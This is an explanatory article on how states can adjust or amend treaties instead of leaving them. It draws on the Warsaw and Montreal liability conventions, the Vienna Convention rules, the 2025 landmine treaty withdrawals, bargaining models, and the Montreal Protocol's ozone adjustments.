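# Adjusting and amending treaties instead of withdrawing from them

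## What can a state do when a treaty no longer suits it?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Its parties are the states, or bodies such as the European Union, that have accepted it. They usually set their obligations at one point in time, for example as a tonnage, a number of tanks or a sum of money, and the text stays the same as prices, technology and the balance of power change. Parties can change the treaty, by procedures that range from a quick vote to a full renegotiation, or they can leave it. The choice matters most where the subject changes fast. Limits on AI would be an extreme case, since the technology changes in months and a treaty amendment can take years.

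### An airline limit that went out of date

The 1929 Warsaw Convention on air travel is a clear example. It capped what an airline owed for a passenger's death or injury at 125,000 gold francs, worth about $8,300 by the 1960s. A conference at The Hague agreed in 1955 to double the cap, but the United States thought this was still too low and would not ratify the change (ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound, usually given after approval at home). In the autumn of 1965, it gave notice that it would leave the convention. In the notice, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of Sept. 1, 1983* (1985), Washington explained that the low limits were its only reason for leaving and that it would stay if the cap rose to at least $75,000 and preferably $100,000.

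On 13 May 1966, two days before the US withdrawal was due to take effect, the airlines that served the United States signed an agreement with the US aviation regulator. They accepted a liability cap of $75,000, including legal costs, and the government revoked its notice of withdrawal. By threatening to leave, the United States had obtained in seven months, at least for flights touching the United States, what ten years of formal amendment had not achieved. No treaty had changed, however, and *The Warsaw System on air carriers liability*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, recounts how governments then tried to make the fix permanent. A 1971 protocol with a much higher limit never became binding. More protocols followed in 1975, and governments eventually replaced the whole system with the Montreal Convention of 1999.

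### The choices

Any state in the American position of 1965 has roughly six options. It can comply and bear the loss, an option that is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. It can also break the treaty. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer notes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that some scholars defend occasional breach as a safety valve. But a serious breach can give the other parties a legal ground to suspend or end the treaty, so a state that only wanted a more favorable figure may lose the whole agreement.

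A state can reinterpret the treaty by reading an ambiguous term in its own favour. The parties can also reinterpret it together, because their later agreements and shared practice count in working out what it means. Reinterpretation is quick and needs no ratification, but it works only on vague wording and cannot change a stated figure, such as 125,000 francs, to 250,000.

A state can suspend the treaty, halting its obligations while formally remaining a party, or withdraw, which is a lawful and complete exit. States tried both in 2025 with the 1997 convention that bans anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice of withdrawal between June and August. These were the first withdrawals since the convention entered into force, according to the demining organisation ITF. The convention postpones the withdrawal of a state at war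 until the war ends, so Ukraine declared a suspension instead. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) on the parties' December meeting records that they regretted the five withdrawals but accepted that the states had a right to them. Regarding Ukraine, the parties affirmed that the convention does not allow suspension.

The remaining option is to change the treaty. This would probably have offered little to the six states in the landmine case, because the convention bans the weapon outright and so contains no limit to loosen. The airline dispute was about a number, which can be adjusted.

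### How a treaty changes

Every treaty change requires adoption, when states fix the wording, and entry into force, when the change becomes legally binding, usually after enough states have ratified it. Even then, its coverage, meaning the states it binds, may not include every party to the treaty. States adopted the Hague deal in September 1955, but it did not enter into force until August 1963, and it did not cover the United States, which had refused to ratify it. States also adopted the 1971 protocol, but it never entered into force.

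The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 supplies default rules for treaties that have none of their own. Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. An amendment is adopted when all the states drawing it up consent or, at an international conference, when two thirds of those voting do. Unless the states agree otherwise, it then enters into force only when every negotiating state has consented to be bound.

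Under Article 40, every party to a multilateral treaty must receive notice of a proposed amendment and may take part in negotiating it, but the amendment binds only those that accept it. Two versions of the treaty can therefore be in force at once. States that accepted the amendment follow the new text with one another and the old text with the other parties. A state that joins later is normally bound by the amended treaty with states that accepted the amendment and by the original with the rest. Article 41 also lets a smaller group modify the treaty among themselves, provided that the treaty does not forbid it, the other parties' rights and duties do not change, and the modification is compatible with the treaty's purpose. The group must tell the other parties what it plans to change.

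### How a state leaves

Under Article 54, a party may withdraw as the treaty's exit clause allows, or at any time if all the parties consent. Helfer cites a study of 142 treaties in which 60 percent had an exit clause, though more than half of the security agreements did not. Most exit clauses require six or twelve months' notice but don't require a party to give reasons. Under Article 55, a treaty does not end merely because withdrawals reduce its membership below the number required for it to enter into force.

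Under Article 56, a party may withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. The party must give at least twelve months' notice. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, traces this rather vague test to a disagreement among the lawyers who drafted the text. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed separate lists of treaties that states could leave, such as alliances and trade agreements, and treaties that should run indefinitely, including disarmament treaties. His colleagues could not agree on the lists.

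The test can still prevent a state from withdrawing. When North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could withdraw, and the Secretary-General held that North Korea needed the consent of every other party. A state that stops meeting its obligations after such a failed withdrawal remains a party and may well be in breach.

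Article 68 lets a state take back its notice of withdrawal at any time before the notice takes effect, as the United States had done in 1966. A state can therefore use notice to bargain, with the date it takes effect as the deadline.

### Why changed circumstances rarely help

Article 62 allows a state to argue that circumstances have changed so much that a treaty should no longer hold, but only on very narrow terms. The change must be fundamental, and the parties must not have foreseen it. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused, or use the article to escape a boundary treaty. Article 65 also requires the state to notify the other parties, normally to give them at least three months to object, and to seek a peaceful settlement if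 any of them does.

In 1992 Hungary announced that it was ending a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build a joint system of dams on the Danube, arguing that circumstances had fundamentally changed. It cited, among other things, the end of the socialist system, the project's shrinking profits and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997. It found that the political conditions of 1977 were not closely enough tied to a treaty about energy, flood control and navigation, and that the fall in expected profits had not radically transformed Hungary's obligations. It also found that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty contained articles "designed to accommodate change" that the parties could have used. The court said the plea should be applied "only in exceptional cases".

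It follows from the environmental point that the better a treaty provides for adapting to change, the weaker a state's claim that changed circumstances release it from the treaty.

Ukraine relied on Article 62 to suspend the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. Human Rights Watch (2025) replied that the article does not apply during armed conflict. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), the Geneva law professor Robert Kolb thinks the war could be seen as a fundamental change of circumstances, but doubts that this argument fits a treaty that prohibits using the weapon under any circumstances. He also finds that Ukraine could not suspend the treaty with immediate effect even if the argument held. Kolb adds that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention entered into force.

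### The procedures for changing a treaty

An *amendment* is a formal change to a treaty's text, and it normally binds only the parties that ratify it. One example is the 1955 Hague Protocol, which doubled the Warsaw Convention's limit on airlines' liability for the death or injury of a passenger.

An *adjustment* changes a limit or schedule already in the treaty. The parties decide on it together, and their decision binds all of them without new ratification. The parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals can tighten their production limits this way.

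Under *tacit acceptance*, a change takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object before then. The Montreal Convention of 1999 used this method to solve the Warsaw problem, where raising the liability cap had taken a diplomatic conference and a threat to leave. Every five years ICAO reviews the liability limits against inflation and notifies the parties of the new figures, as the UK Department for Transport's *Explanatory Note* sets out. The new limits take effect six months later unless a majority of the parties register their disapproval within the first three months. No majority did so in 2024, according to ICAO's *Revision of limits of liability under the Montreal Convention of 1999* (2024). The limit up to which an airline is liable regardless of fault, originally 100,000 special drawing rights (a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on several currencies), rose to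 151,880. That was about $202,500, by the conversion in ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024).

An *opt-out* is a party's right to stay in a treaty while refusing a particular change to it. The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's (WHO) rules on the spread of disease, include this right. Members had until 19 July 2025 to reject a set of amendments, and those that did not were bound from 19 September, according to the South Centre (2025), a policy institute of developing countries. The WHO's new Pandemic Agreement, by contrast, needs ratification, so a state that does nothing is not bound by it. The United States rejected the amendments one day before the deadline (HHS, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*, 2025). It was already leaving the WHO by then, so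 its rejection is not evidence that opt-outs keep states in treaties.

A *review conference* is a scheduled meeting at which the parties assess how a treaty works and may agree on further steps. The parties to the landmine convention held one in Siem Reap, Cambodia, in November 2024, and they now follow a five-year action plan named after the city. The plan does not change the convention's text. States submitted the first notices of withdrawal seven months after the conference.

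### Four families of amendment rules

Treaty drafters have combined rules on adoption, entry into force and coverage in dozens of ways. Most of the differences concern whether one state can block a change for everybody, and whether it can decline the change for itself while staying in the treaty. These two questions divide the combinations into four families. Suppose a treaty has ten parties, eight want to lower a limit and two object, and any majority rule requires three quarters, a typical *qualified majority* (a voting threshold above one half).

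| Family | Can one state block the change for all? | Can a state decline it and stay? | Result with two objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Yes | No | The change fails and all ten keep the old limit. |
| Soft veto | Yes, at adoption | Yes, by not ratifying | The change fails if either objector blocks it. If both let it pass and then do not ratify, eight have the new limit and two the old. |
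| Soft majority | No | Yes | Eight have the new limit and two keep the old. |
| Hard majority | No | No | The new limit binds everyone who stays. The two objectors accept it or leave. |

The soft veto allows some insincerity. Blocking a text that eight other states want attracts attention, so a government may find it easier to join the consensus and then quietly never ratify the text.

A soft majority gets the change through but divides the treaty. Ten states form 45 pairs. If two states hold out, the new limit applies to the 28 pairs among the other eight, and the old limit applies to the remaining 17. A fifth of the members therefore keep more than a third of the pairs under the old rule. This may be only a nuisance if the limit is on something like compensation for passengers, but in an arms treaty the eight would be accepting a tighter limit than their two rivals.

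Hard majority rules keep all parties under the same terms, but some treat dissenters more harshly than others. Members of the International Tropical Timber Agreement that fail to ratify an amendment within 90 days of its reaching the required support cease to be parties. Other treaties bind dissenters unless they choose to withdraw. The inflation rule for airlines works much like the second kind. In a treaty with ten parties, six would have to object to stop an increase, and if only two objected, the new limit would still apply to them. Many treaties also combine different types of amendment rule, with a strict one for the main text and a looser one for annexes that contain numbers and lists.

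If the two objectors leave, neither the old limit nor the new one binds them, and the eight may end up less restrained than before the vote. How much harm this does depends on which two leave. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, allows a majority to bind the other parties to an amendment but gives a veto to the three original parties: the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom.

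## When would a state prefer an adjusted treaty to leaving?

A state does better by staying in a treaty if the treaty gives it more than its *outside option*, which is what it expects to get if it leaves or the treaty collapses. When the outside option improves, the other parties can sometimes keep the state in by offering it better terms. This works only if the treaty yields enough to satisfy every party and the offer comes before the state gives up waiting.

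### A worked example

A hypothetical treaty between two states, A and B, yields benefits worth 10 a year, which they split equally. B's outside option is worth 4 a year. A's is also worth 4 when it signs, but rises to 5.5 after A finds a new ally or develops a new technology.

A would now do better outside the treaty, but the treaty is still worth saving because the two states would get only 9.5 between them without it. Any share for A between 5.5 and 6 leaves both at least as well off as they would be outside. If A gets 5.75 and B gets 4.25, for example, each gets 0.25 a year more than it would outside.

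If A's outside option rises to 7 instead, the two outside options total 11, more than the treaty yields. No split can then keep both states in, so a better amendment procedure would make no difference.

A's outside option includes any treaty benefits it would keep after leaving. A state that leaves a trade agreement may lose its partners' low tariffs, whereas one that leaves an air pollution treaty still gets cleaner air. Boockmann and Thurner (2002), in *Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties*, note that expelling states for refusing an amendment makes little sense in such a treaty, since it only gives them another reason to free-ride. Of the 400 environmental treaty texts they examined, only 21 require a state that rejects an amendment to leave.

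The example also assumes that A and B can shift benefits between them in any amount. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay show in a model of bargaining that cooperation is generally inefficient when states cannot compensate each other with side payments. Unlike a payment limit, a ban on a weapon is not easy to divide, and the parties may have nothing else to offer the state that wants to leave.

### How long A will wait

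Suppose that A looks five years ahead and that the treaty requires one year's notice of withdrawal. If A gives notice today, it gets 5 during the notice year and 5.5 in each of the next four years, or 27 in total.

A could instead wait for an amendment that raises its share to 6. If the amendment takes *d* years to enter into force, A gets 5 for *d* years and 6 for the rest, which comes to 5*d* + 6(5 − *d*) = 30 − *d*. Waiting is therefore better than leaving only if the delay is under three years. A smaller offer buys less time:

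| A's new share | Total over five years if the change is immediate | Longest delay A will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 3 years |
| 5.75 | 28.75 | 2 years and 4 months |
| 5.5 | 27.5 | 1 year |

If the notice period were longer, A would wait a little longer. With two years' notice, leaving would bring it only 26.5, so it would wait up to three and a half years for a share of 6.

A must also believe that the amendment will happen. If the process takes two years and succeeds, A gets 28. If it fails and A only then gives notice, A gets 26. With an even chance of failure, A can expect 27, the same as it would get by leaving at once. So even a fairly quick and generous amendment will not keep A in the treaty if A doubts that the others will ratify it.

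### Why B may stall

B would rather give A a share of 5.75 than lose the treaty, but it gets 5 a year for as long as A stays on the old terms and would get only 4.25 on the new ones. Its best plan is therefore to delay the change until just before A would leave.

That moment is hard to judge because B cannot observe A's outside option directly and A has an obvious reason to exaggerate it. If B mistakes a real threat for a bluff, A leaves and both lose. Together they would get 48 over five years, compared with 50 if they had kept the treaty. B's delay may also be hard to recognise as a refusal if B has voted for the amendment but not ratified it. Ratification of the updated Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was held up for years, as a later section describes.

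A longer-lasting treaty can make the stalling worse. In Fearon's (1998) *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, states first bargain over which deal to adopt and then have to enforce it. A long future helps with enforcement, because cheating today puts many years of benefits at risk. But it also raises the stakes of the bargaining, so both states hold out for longer. In the example, if A gets 6 a year instead of 5.5, B loses 2.5 over five years and 10 over twenty.

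A can put pressure on B by giving notice of withdrawal, which it can still take back if B gives way. B will then lose its 5 a year in twelve months unless it agrees to a deal, and it should accept any that leaves it more than 4. However, many amendments take longer than twelve months. The airlines' agreement of 1966 was reached before the American deadline, but no parliament had to ratify it.

### Setting a date for renegotiation

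Parties can also limit stalling by letting the treaty expire. Suppose it runs for only two years, after which A and B must agree on new terms. When it expires, B's fallback drops from 5 to 4, so B has a reason to settle. If the two states divide the gain from renewal evenly, A gets 5.75 in each of the remaining three years and 27.25 over all five, slightly more than it would get by giving notice at the start. If the first term were three years, A would get only 26.5 and would leave before the talks began.

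The political scientist Barbara Koremenos developed the main theory of treaty terms that plan for renegotiation. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that do not know how a treaty will divide the gains and find out only from experience. The more uncertain they are about the division, the more useful it is to limit the treaty's duration and plan a renegotiation. This is less useful when there is more "noise", or variation in results that the treaty did not cause. If a country's fishing fleet has a bad year under a new quota, the cause may be the quota or the weather. When the parties cannot tell which, they have less information to guide a renegotiation.

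Her main case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Networked Nonproliferation* recounts that Italy objected to a permanent treaty during the negotiations. Italy's delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against imprisoning future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, except for states that gave six months' notice. The negotiators settled on an initial term of 25 years.

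In that model, the states learn how the treaty divides the gains, whereas A's problem is that its position outside the treaty has changed. Koremenos addresses a problem closer to A's in *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (2002), arguing that well-chosen terms on duration and renegotiation can sustain cooperation through unpredictable shifts in bargaining power. Her case is the international coffee agreements. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she adds that some states would not sign at all if they expected circumstances to alter their benefits, and that a limited term insures them against such changes.

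Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) analyses a random sample of agreements, and the typical one has a finite duration. Environmental treaties seem to be an exception, as all 400 texts in Boockmann and Thurner's collection run indefinitely. One likely reason is that expiry puts the whole treaty at risk even if nobody is dissatisfied with it. The parties must also negotiate the full treaty again each time, a burden that Koremenos includes in her theory.

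If no date is set for revising a treaty, it may not last long enough for the parties to correct it. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements that any party can quit at any time and that favour one party, but the parties learn which one only as disputes arise. A state that loses the first few disputes may decide to leave before anyone has proposed a new split of the benefits.

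### Temporary relief

Some changes in a state's position last only a year or two. Many trade agreements deal with these through an *escape clause*, which lets a party temporarily suspend some of its obligations without breaking or leaving the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, argue that such clauses make sense when governments cannot predict how much pressure they will face at home, such as from an industry that suddenly loses business to imports.

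In their model, a state must pay to use the clause, because otherwise it would use it all the time. Suppose A's outside option is still 4, but in one bad year ignoring the treaty would be worth 7 to A and would leave B with 4. If A can do this by paying B 1.5, both end up with 5.5, more than either gets in a normal year. In a milder year, when ignoring the treaty is worth only 6, A would have 4.5 after the payment. That is less than it gets by complying, so it complies.

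The penalty for using the escape clause must be neither too low nor too high. If there were no penalty, A would use the clause in the mild year too, and B would lose each time. A would not use it even in the bad year if the penalty were above 2. Rosendorff and Milner expect that when the penalty is too high, a government facing a severe shock will abandon the agreement instead. They also think escape clauses make agreements easier to conclude, since states have less reason to fight over the original terms if they can get relief from them later. This would reduce the delay Fearon describes.

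A needs new terms because an escape clause does not solve its original problem. If A's outside option has permanently risen to 5.5, paying 1.5 every year would leave it with only 4.

Practice in trade has also differed from the model. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main world trade agreement before 1995, used its escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. But compensation, and retaliation against states that did not provide it, dwindled until they hardly mattered, according to research by Krzysztof Pelc that Helfer reviews. Members relied instead on criteria that a state had to meet before it could use the clause. Other states could challenge its claim before a dispute body, as they did when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002. It may be enough, then, for escape to be difficult to justify, even without compensation or retaliation.

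### Withdrawal as insurance and as a threat

The right to withdraw can make a treaty more attractive. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy, because states can make larger commitments when they are able to drop them if the treaty turns out badly. Suppose that A, before signing, thinks its outside option may soon rise from 4 to 7. If A could never leave, it would refuse to join if it thought the chance of that rise was above one in three, because staying out would then be worth more than 5 a year on average. If A can leave freely, it does better to join and collect 5 a year until its outside option rises.

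Most treaties offer some flexibility. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, finds withdrawal clauses in 70 percent of the agreements in her sample and escape clauses in 19 percent. Only about 6 percent have no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no limit on their duration.

Leaving a withdrawal clause out of a treaty does not reliably keep states in. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950, although neither organisation's founding treaty had such a clause. All of them came back within a few years. Helfer observes that the returning states went along with the polite fiction that they had only stopped participating for a while. He suggests that banning withdrawal may not be the best way to promote cooperation.

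Withdrawal also gives a state more influence, or "voice", a term Helfer takes from the economist Albert Hirschman. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO in the 1980s, taking its funding with it, and rejoined both after they had changed in ways it wanted. In the 1990s the United States and the European Communities used a bolder version of the same tactic. They withdrew from the old GATT, which gave developing countries special benefits, and ratified the new World Trade Organization agreements as a single package. Developing countries had to accept the package or lose their trade terms with the two largest markets.

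In the worked example, a state can use voice, meaning press for changes from inside the treaty, only if it would do better outside or can make the others believe it would. With an outside option of 4, A would lose 5 a year by leaving, so its threat to leave is not very convincing. In the GATT case, the two powers improved their own outside options and also made everyone else's worse.

For *Terminating to Renegotiate?*, Huikuri (2024) interviewed policymakers about the investment treaties that Ecuador and Indonesia ended. The terminations led to some new negotiations, but governments were unlikely to leave only to bring these about. They left when withdrawal was popular enough at home to make up for the damage to their reputation abroad. Offering such a government better terms may do little to keep it in a treaty, since it would lose the domestic benefit of leaving if it accepted.

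### States that expect to grow stronger

A state that expects its alternatives to a treaty to improve will think about withdrawal before it signs. Meyer (2010) argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* that such a state gives something up when it accepts terms that make leaving difficult. It will therefore ask for compensation, either a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out, such as a withdrawal clause or an expiry date.

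Suppose that A and B both know at signing that A's outside option will be 5.5 a year from the second year. If leaving is easy, A can accept an even split for the first year and insist on 5.5 after that, which gives it 27 over five years. If leaving is impossible, A needs 5.4 a year from the start to get the same total. B gets 23 in both cases, provided that A later asks for no more than 5.5. If A pushed for 6, B would get only 21, so a cautious B might prefer to give A more in the first year in exchange for a treaty that A cannot leave.

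Meyer uses this reasoning to explain why weak agreements often become stricter over time, and why treaties among many states tend to be easier to leave than treaties between two. It also implies that the states most likely to need an adjustment later will resist being bound now. If B refuses to compensate A for committing at the start, B must be ready to renegotiate quickly when A's position improves.

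### The case against easy amendment

Boockmann and Thurner agree that a quick amendment procedure helps treaties adapt and gives dissatisfied states an alternative to leaving, but argue that it also makes states less willing to invest in compliance. They are concerned with money that a state or its companies cannot get back. The 1954 convention on oil pollution at sea limited how much oil a tanker could discharge but left the method open. Its 1973 replacement required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. An owner who has paid for these tanks cannot recover the cost if the convention collapses.

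Suppose that, before anyone's outside option changes, B can spend 3.5 on equipment that raises the treaty's yield by 1 a year for five years and is worthless outside the treaty. If B keeps the extra yield, it makes a profit of 1.5. But once B has spent the money, it has more to lose than A, and A can threaten to leave unless B shares the proceeds. If A gets half of them from the first year, B receives only 2.5 for the 3.5 it spent. B can foresee this, so it will not buy the equipment. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*.

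A slow procedure protects B here. If A needs *d* years to get its half, B receives 2.5 + 0.5*d*, which covers the cost once the delay reaches two years. This is awkward for treaty designers because a three-year delay was enough to make A leave in the earlier case.

Parties to a private contract can reduce the problem by agreeing in advance who will have more bargaining power in a renegotiation and what a court should enforce if the talks fail. States have no such court, so when their talks fail, their only fallback is usually to stop cooperating.

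Boockmann and Thurner think that majority voting probably makes hold-up worse. In a treaty with ten parties and a three-quarters rule, a state that wants concessions needs the votes of only seven others, and it can play different groups off against each other. Even if no state makes threats, one that has invested heavily may be outvoted and lose the return on its investment. Governments that dislike risk will therefore insist on unanimity where the sums are large, or spend less.

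On this view, a separate ratification step can strengthen a treaty when a majority can adopt changes that some parties dislike. It makes clear which version binds each state, and the states that ratify commit to carrying out the changes. A government deciding whether to pay for new equipment can then check which of its partners have accepted the same obligations.

The evidence for the theory is suggestive at best, and Boockmann and Thurner leave a proper statistical test to others. They find that environmental treaties of the 1990s had stricter amendment rules than those of the 1970s, and suggest that the later treaties required more irreversible spending. Three treaties in their collection share a particularly strict combination of rules. Two call for technology or equipment to deal with marine pollution, which fits the theory, but the third protects Antarctic animals and plants and involves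 no obvious investment.

Even under strict amendment rules, a state can extract concessions from its partners by threatening to withdraw or stop complying. The rules therefore protect B's equipment only if leaving would also hurt the state that leaves, and Meyer's rising states will want something in return for accepting that.

### Fixed duties and adjustable limits

Parties can make a treaty's core duties hard to change and its numbers easy to change. In the example, A and B could agree that whoever pays for equipment keeps the extra yield, and require full ratification by both to alter that rule. They could let a simple joint decision adjust the split of the original 10. B could then safely buy the equipment, and A could still get its 5.5 or more without waiting for two parliaments. B might still refuse to adjust the split, but it would have to do so openly.

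States already draft many treaties in roughly this way. Boockmann and Thurner compared 102 main environmental treaties with their annexes and appendices:

| Rule | Main treaties | Annexes and appendices | Appendices to annexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A qualified majority can adopt a change | 33% | 41% | 58% |
| A change takes effect without ratification unless enough parties object | 3% | 17% | 71% |

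They had predicted this pattern, reasoning that a text about one narrow subject puts less investment at risk. But the last column covers only 24 texts. When they looked at the rules on adoption, entry into force and arbitration together, ordinary annexes were no more flexible than main treaties.

States also tend to add safeguards when they give up the veto. Boockmann and Thurner found 17 texts that let a majority adopt a change without ratification and also provide for binding arbitration of disputes. All but one let a state opt out of the change. The opt-out protects the state's investment from a hostile vote, but the other parties can still depart from the terms on which the state invested.

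The line between duties and numbers can be hard to draw, because investments often depend on the numbers. A company that builds a factory to make a substitute for a restricted chemical loses customers if the parties relax the limit. Parties can reduce this risk by allowing changes in only one direction or by tying them to a formula. An airline, for example, can estimate years ahead what it might owe under liability limits that follow inflation.

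## How does the Montreal Protocol bind countries to limits they never ratified?

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and halons, which were used to put out fires. It entered into force on 1 January 1989 and now has 198 parties, including the European Union.

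The parties can use an adjustment to change the limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers, but they need an amendment to add a new chemical.

### The steps of an adjustment

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the procedure:

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects, and the cost and availability of alternatives. Article 6 requires an assessment at least every four years.
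2. The treaty's secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If they have exhausted those efforts, they can adopt the adjustment by a vote "as a last resort".
5. The UN Secretary-General, who is the treaty's depositary (the keeper of its official records), notifies every party of the decision.
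6. Six months after that notice, the adjustment binds all parties, unless they have chosen another date.

The parties adopted a set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and the notice went out on 5 February 1996. Most of the changes became binding on 5 August 1996, eight months after adoption, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995). Counting from when the proposals had to be circulated, the process took at least 14 months, which is fast for a treaty but slow compared with AI development.

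An adjustment can also change how much each chemical counts towards a limit. The limits apply to weighted totals, in which a tonne of the most common CFCs counts as 1 and a tonne of one halon counts as 10. In 1995 the parties lowered the weight of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6.

Parliaments have no vote at any of these steps, and no party can opt out, so adjustments belong to the hard majority family. A party that objects can withdraw with a year's notice, though none ever has. If a government had given notice the day after the Vienna meeting, the adjustments would still have bound it for four months before its withdrawal took effect.

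### Who could outvote whom

Under the 1987 text, an adjustment needed support from two thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few large consumers could therefore block a change together, no matter how many small countries wanted it.

The drafters made it harder to abandon the treaty's main cut than to deepen it. The original text, reprinted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003), required the parties to halve their CFC consumption from July 1998. They could cancel this step only by a two-thirds majority that also represented two thirds of consumption, which gave some protection to companies developing substitutes.

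In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with a new voting rule. The rule, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)*, requires two thirds of all votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. A country counts as developing only if it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the chemicals in the original treaty.

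If 70 developing countries and 30 richer ones vote, an adjustment needs 67 votes, including at least 36 from the developing countries and 16 from the richer ones. Fifteen richer countries can therefore block it even if everyone else is in favour. In 1990, when many developing countries had yet to join, the double majority mainly protected them from being outnumbered, but now that they are most of the membership, it protects the richer countries more.

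On paper, the rule allows fewer than half of the parties to bind the rest. The treaty's rules of procedure require two thirds of the parties to be present for a decision, or 132 of the current 198. If all 132 voted, 88 votes would be enough, as long as they included a majority of each group.

The parties appear never to have voted on an adjustment. Accounts of the protocol generally describe all adjustments as consensus decisions, and the adopted texts record no vote counts. The possibility of a vote may still put pressure on a lone holdout, but there is no good way to measure this.

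In the early years the parties also had a practical reason to avoid voting. The new voting rule was part of an amendment, so it bound only the parties that ratified it. By the end of July 1993, 65 had done so, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) printed the old and new rules side by side. If the parties had voted on the adjustments of November 1992, they might first have had to argue about which rule applied.

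### From a 50 percent cut to a ban

The CFC limits changed faster than any others. The table gives the consumption that each version of the treaty allowed developed countries, as a percentage of their consumption in 1986:

| Year | 1987 text | After the 1990 adjustment | After the 1992 adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
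| 1998 | 80, then 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Over these seven years, the 1987 text would have let a country use, in total, almost five times as much CFC as it had used in 1986. The 1990 adjustment cut that total to about two and a half times 1986 use, and the 1992 adjustment cut it to half of 1986 use. These figures exclude uses that the parties later agreed were essential.

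The 1990 adjustment, adopted in London, dropped a 20 percent cut due in July 1993 in exchange for bringing the 50 percent cut forward from 1998 to 1995 and adding a complete phase-out by 2000. It also committed the parties to review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up. They did so in Copenhagen that November.

The Copenhagen adjustment became binding on 23 September 1993, about three months before the limit fell to 25 percent. An amendment would have taken effect too late, since the one the parties adopted at the same meeting did not enter into force until June 1994.

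The original treaty let developing countries delay compliance by ten years, and in 1995 the parties decided that this delay would apply to the London schedule rather than the stricter Copenhagen one. Developing countries therefore had to end their CFC use by 2010.

This left a gap, because factories in developed countries could still make CFCs to meet developing countries' basic needs. The parties closed it with another adjustment, in Beijing in 1999. It limited this production to 80 percent of its 1995–1997 average from 2003, 50 percent from 2005, 15 percent from 2007 and zero from 2010. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, which also includes the later texts, shows similar steps for halons and methyl bromide.

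### Speeding up the HCFC phase-out

Many users replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer. Under the 1995 adjustments, developing countries did not have to limit their HCFC use until 2016, when they had to freeze it at its 2015 level. They then had until 2040 to stop. The more HCFCs a country used in 2015, the more it could use afterwards, so the schedule rewarded countries for increasing their use before the freeze.

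In September 2007 the parties met in Montreal and adopted an adjustment to speed this up, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks. Developing countries now had to freeze their use in 2013 at its average level in 2009 and 2010. They had to cut it by 10 percent by 2015, 35 percent by 2020 and 67.5 percent by 2025, and end it by 2030. Developed countries kept their end date of 2030 but had to cut use by 75 percent instead of 65 percent by 2010.

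The deal gave developing countries an allowance averaging 2.5 percent of their baseline a year from 2030 to 2040, mainly so that owners could keep existing cooling equipment running. In July 2025, the parties were reviewing whether the allowance was still needed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025).

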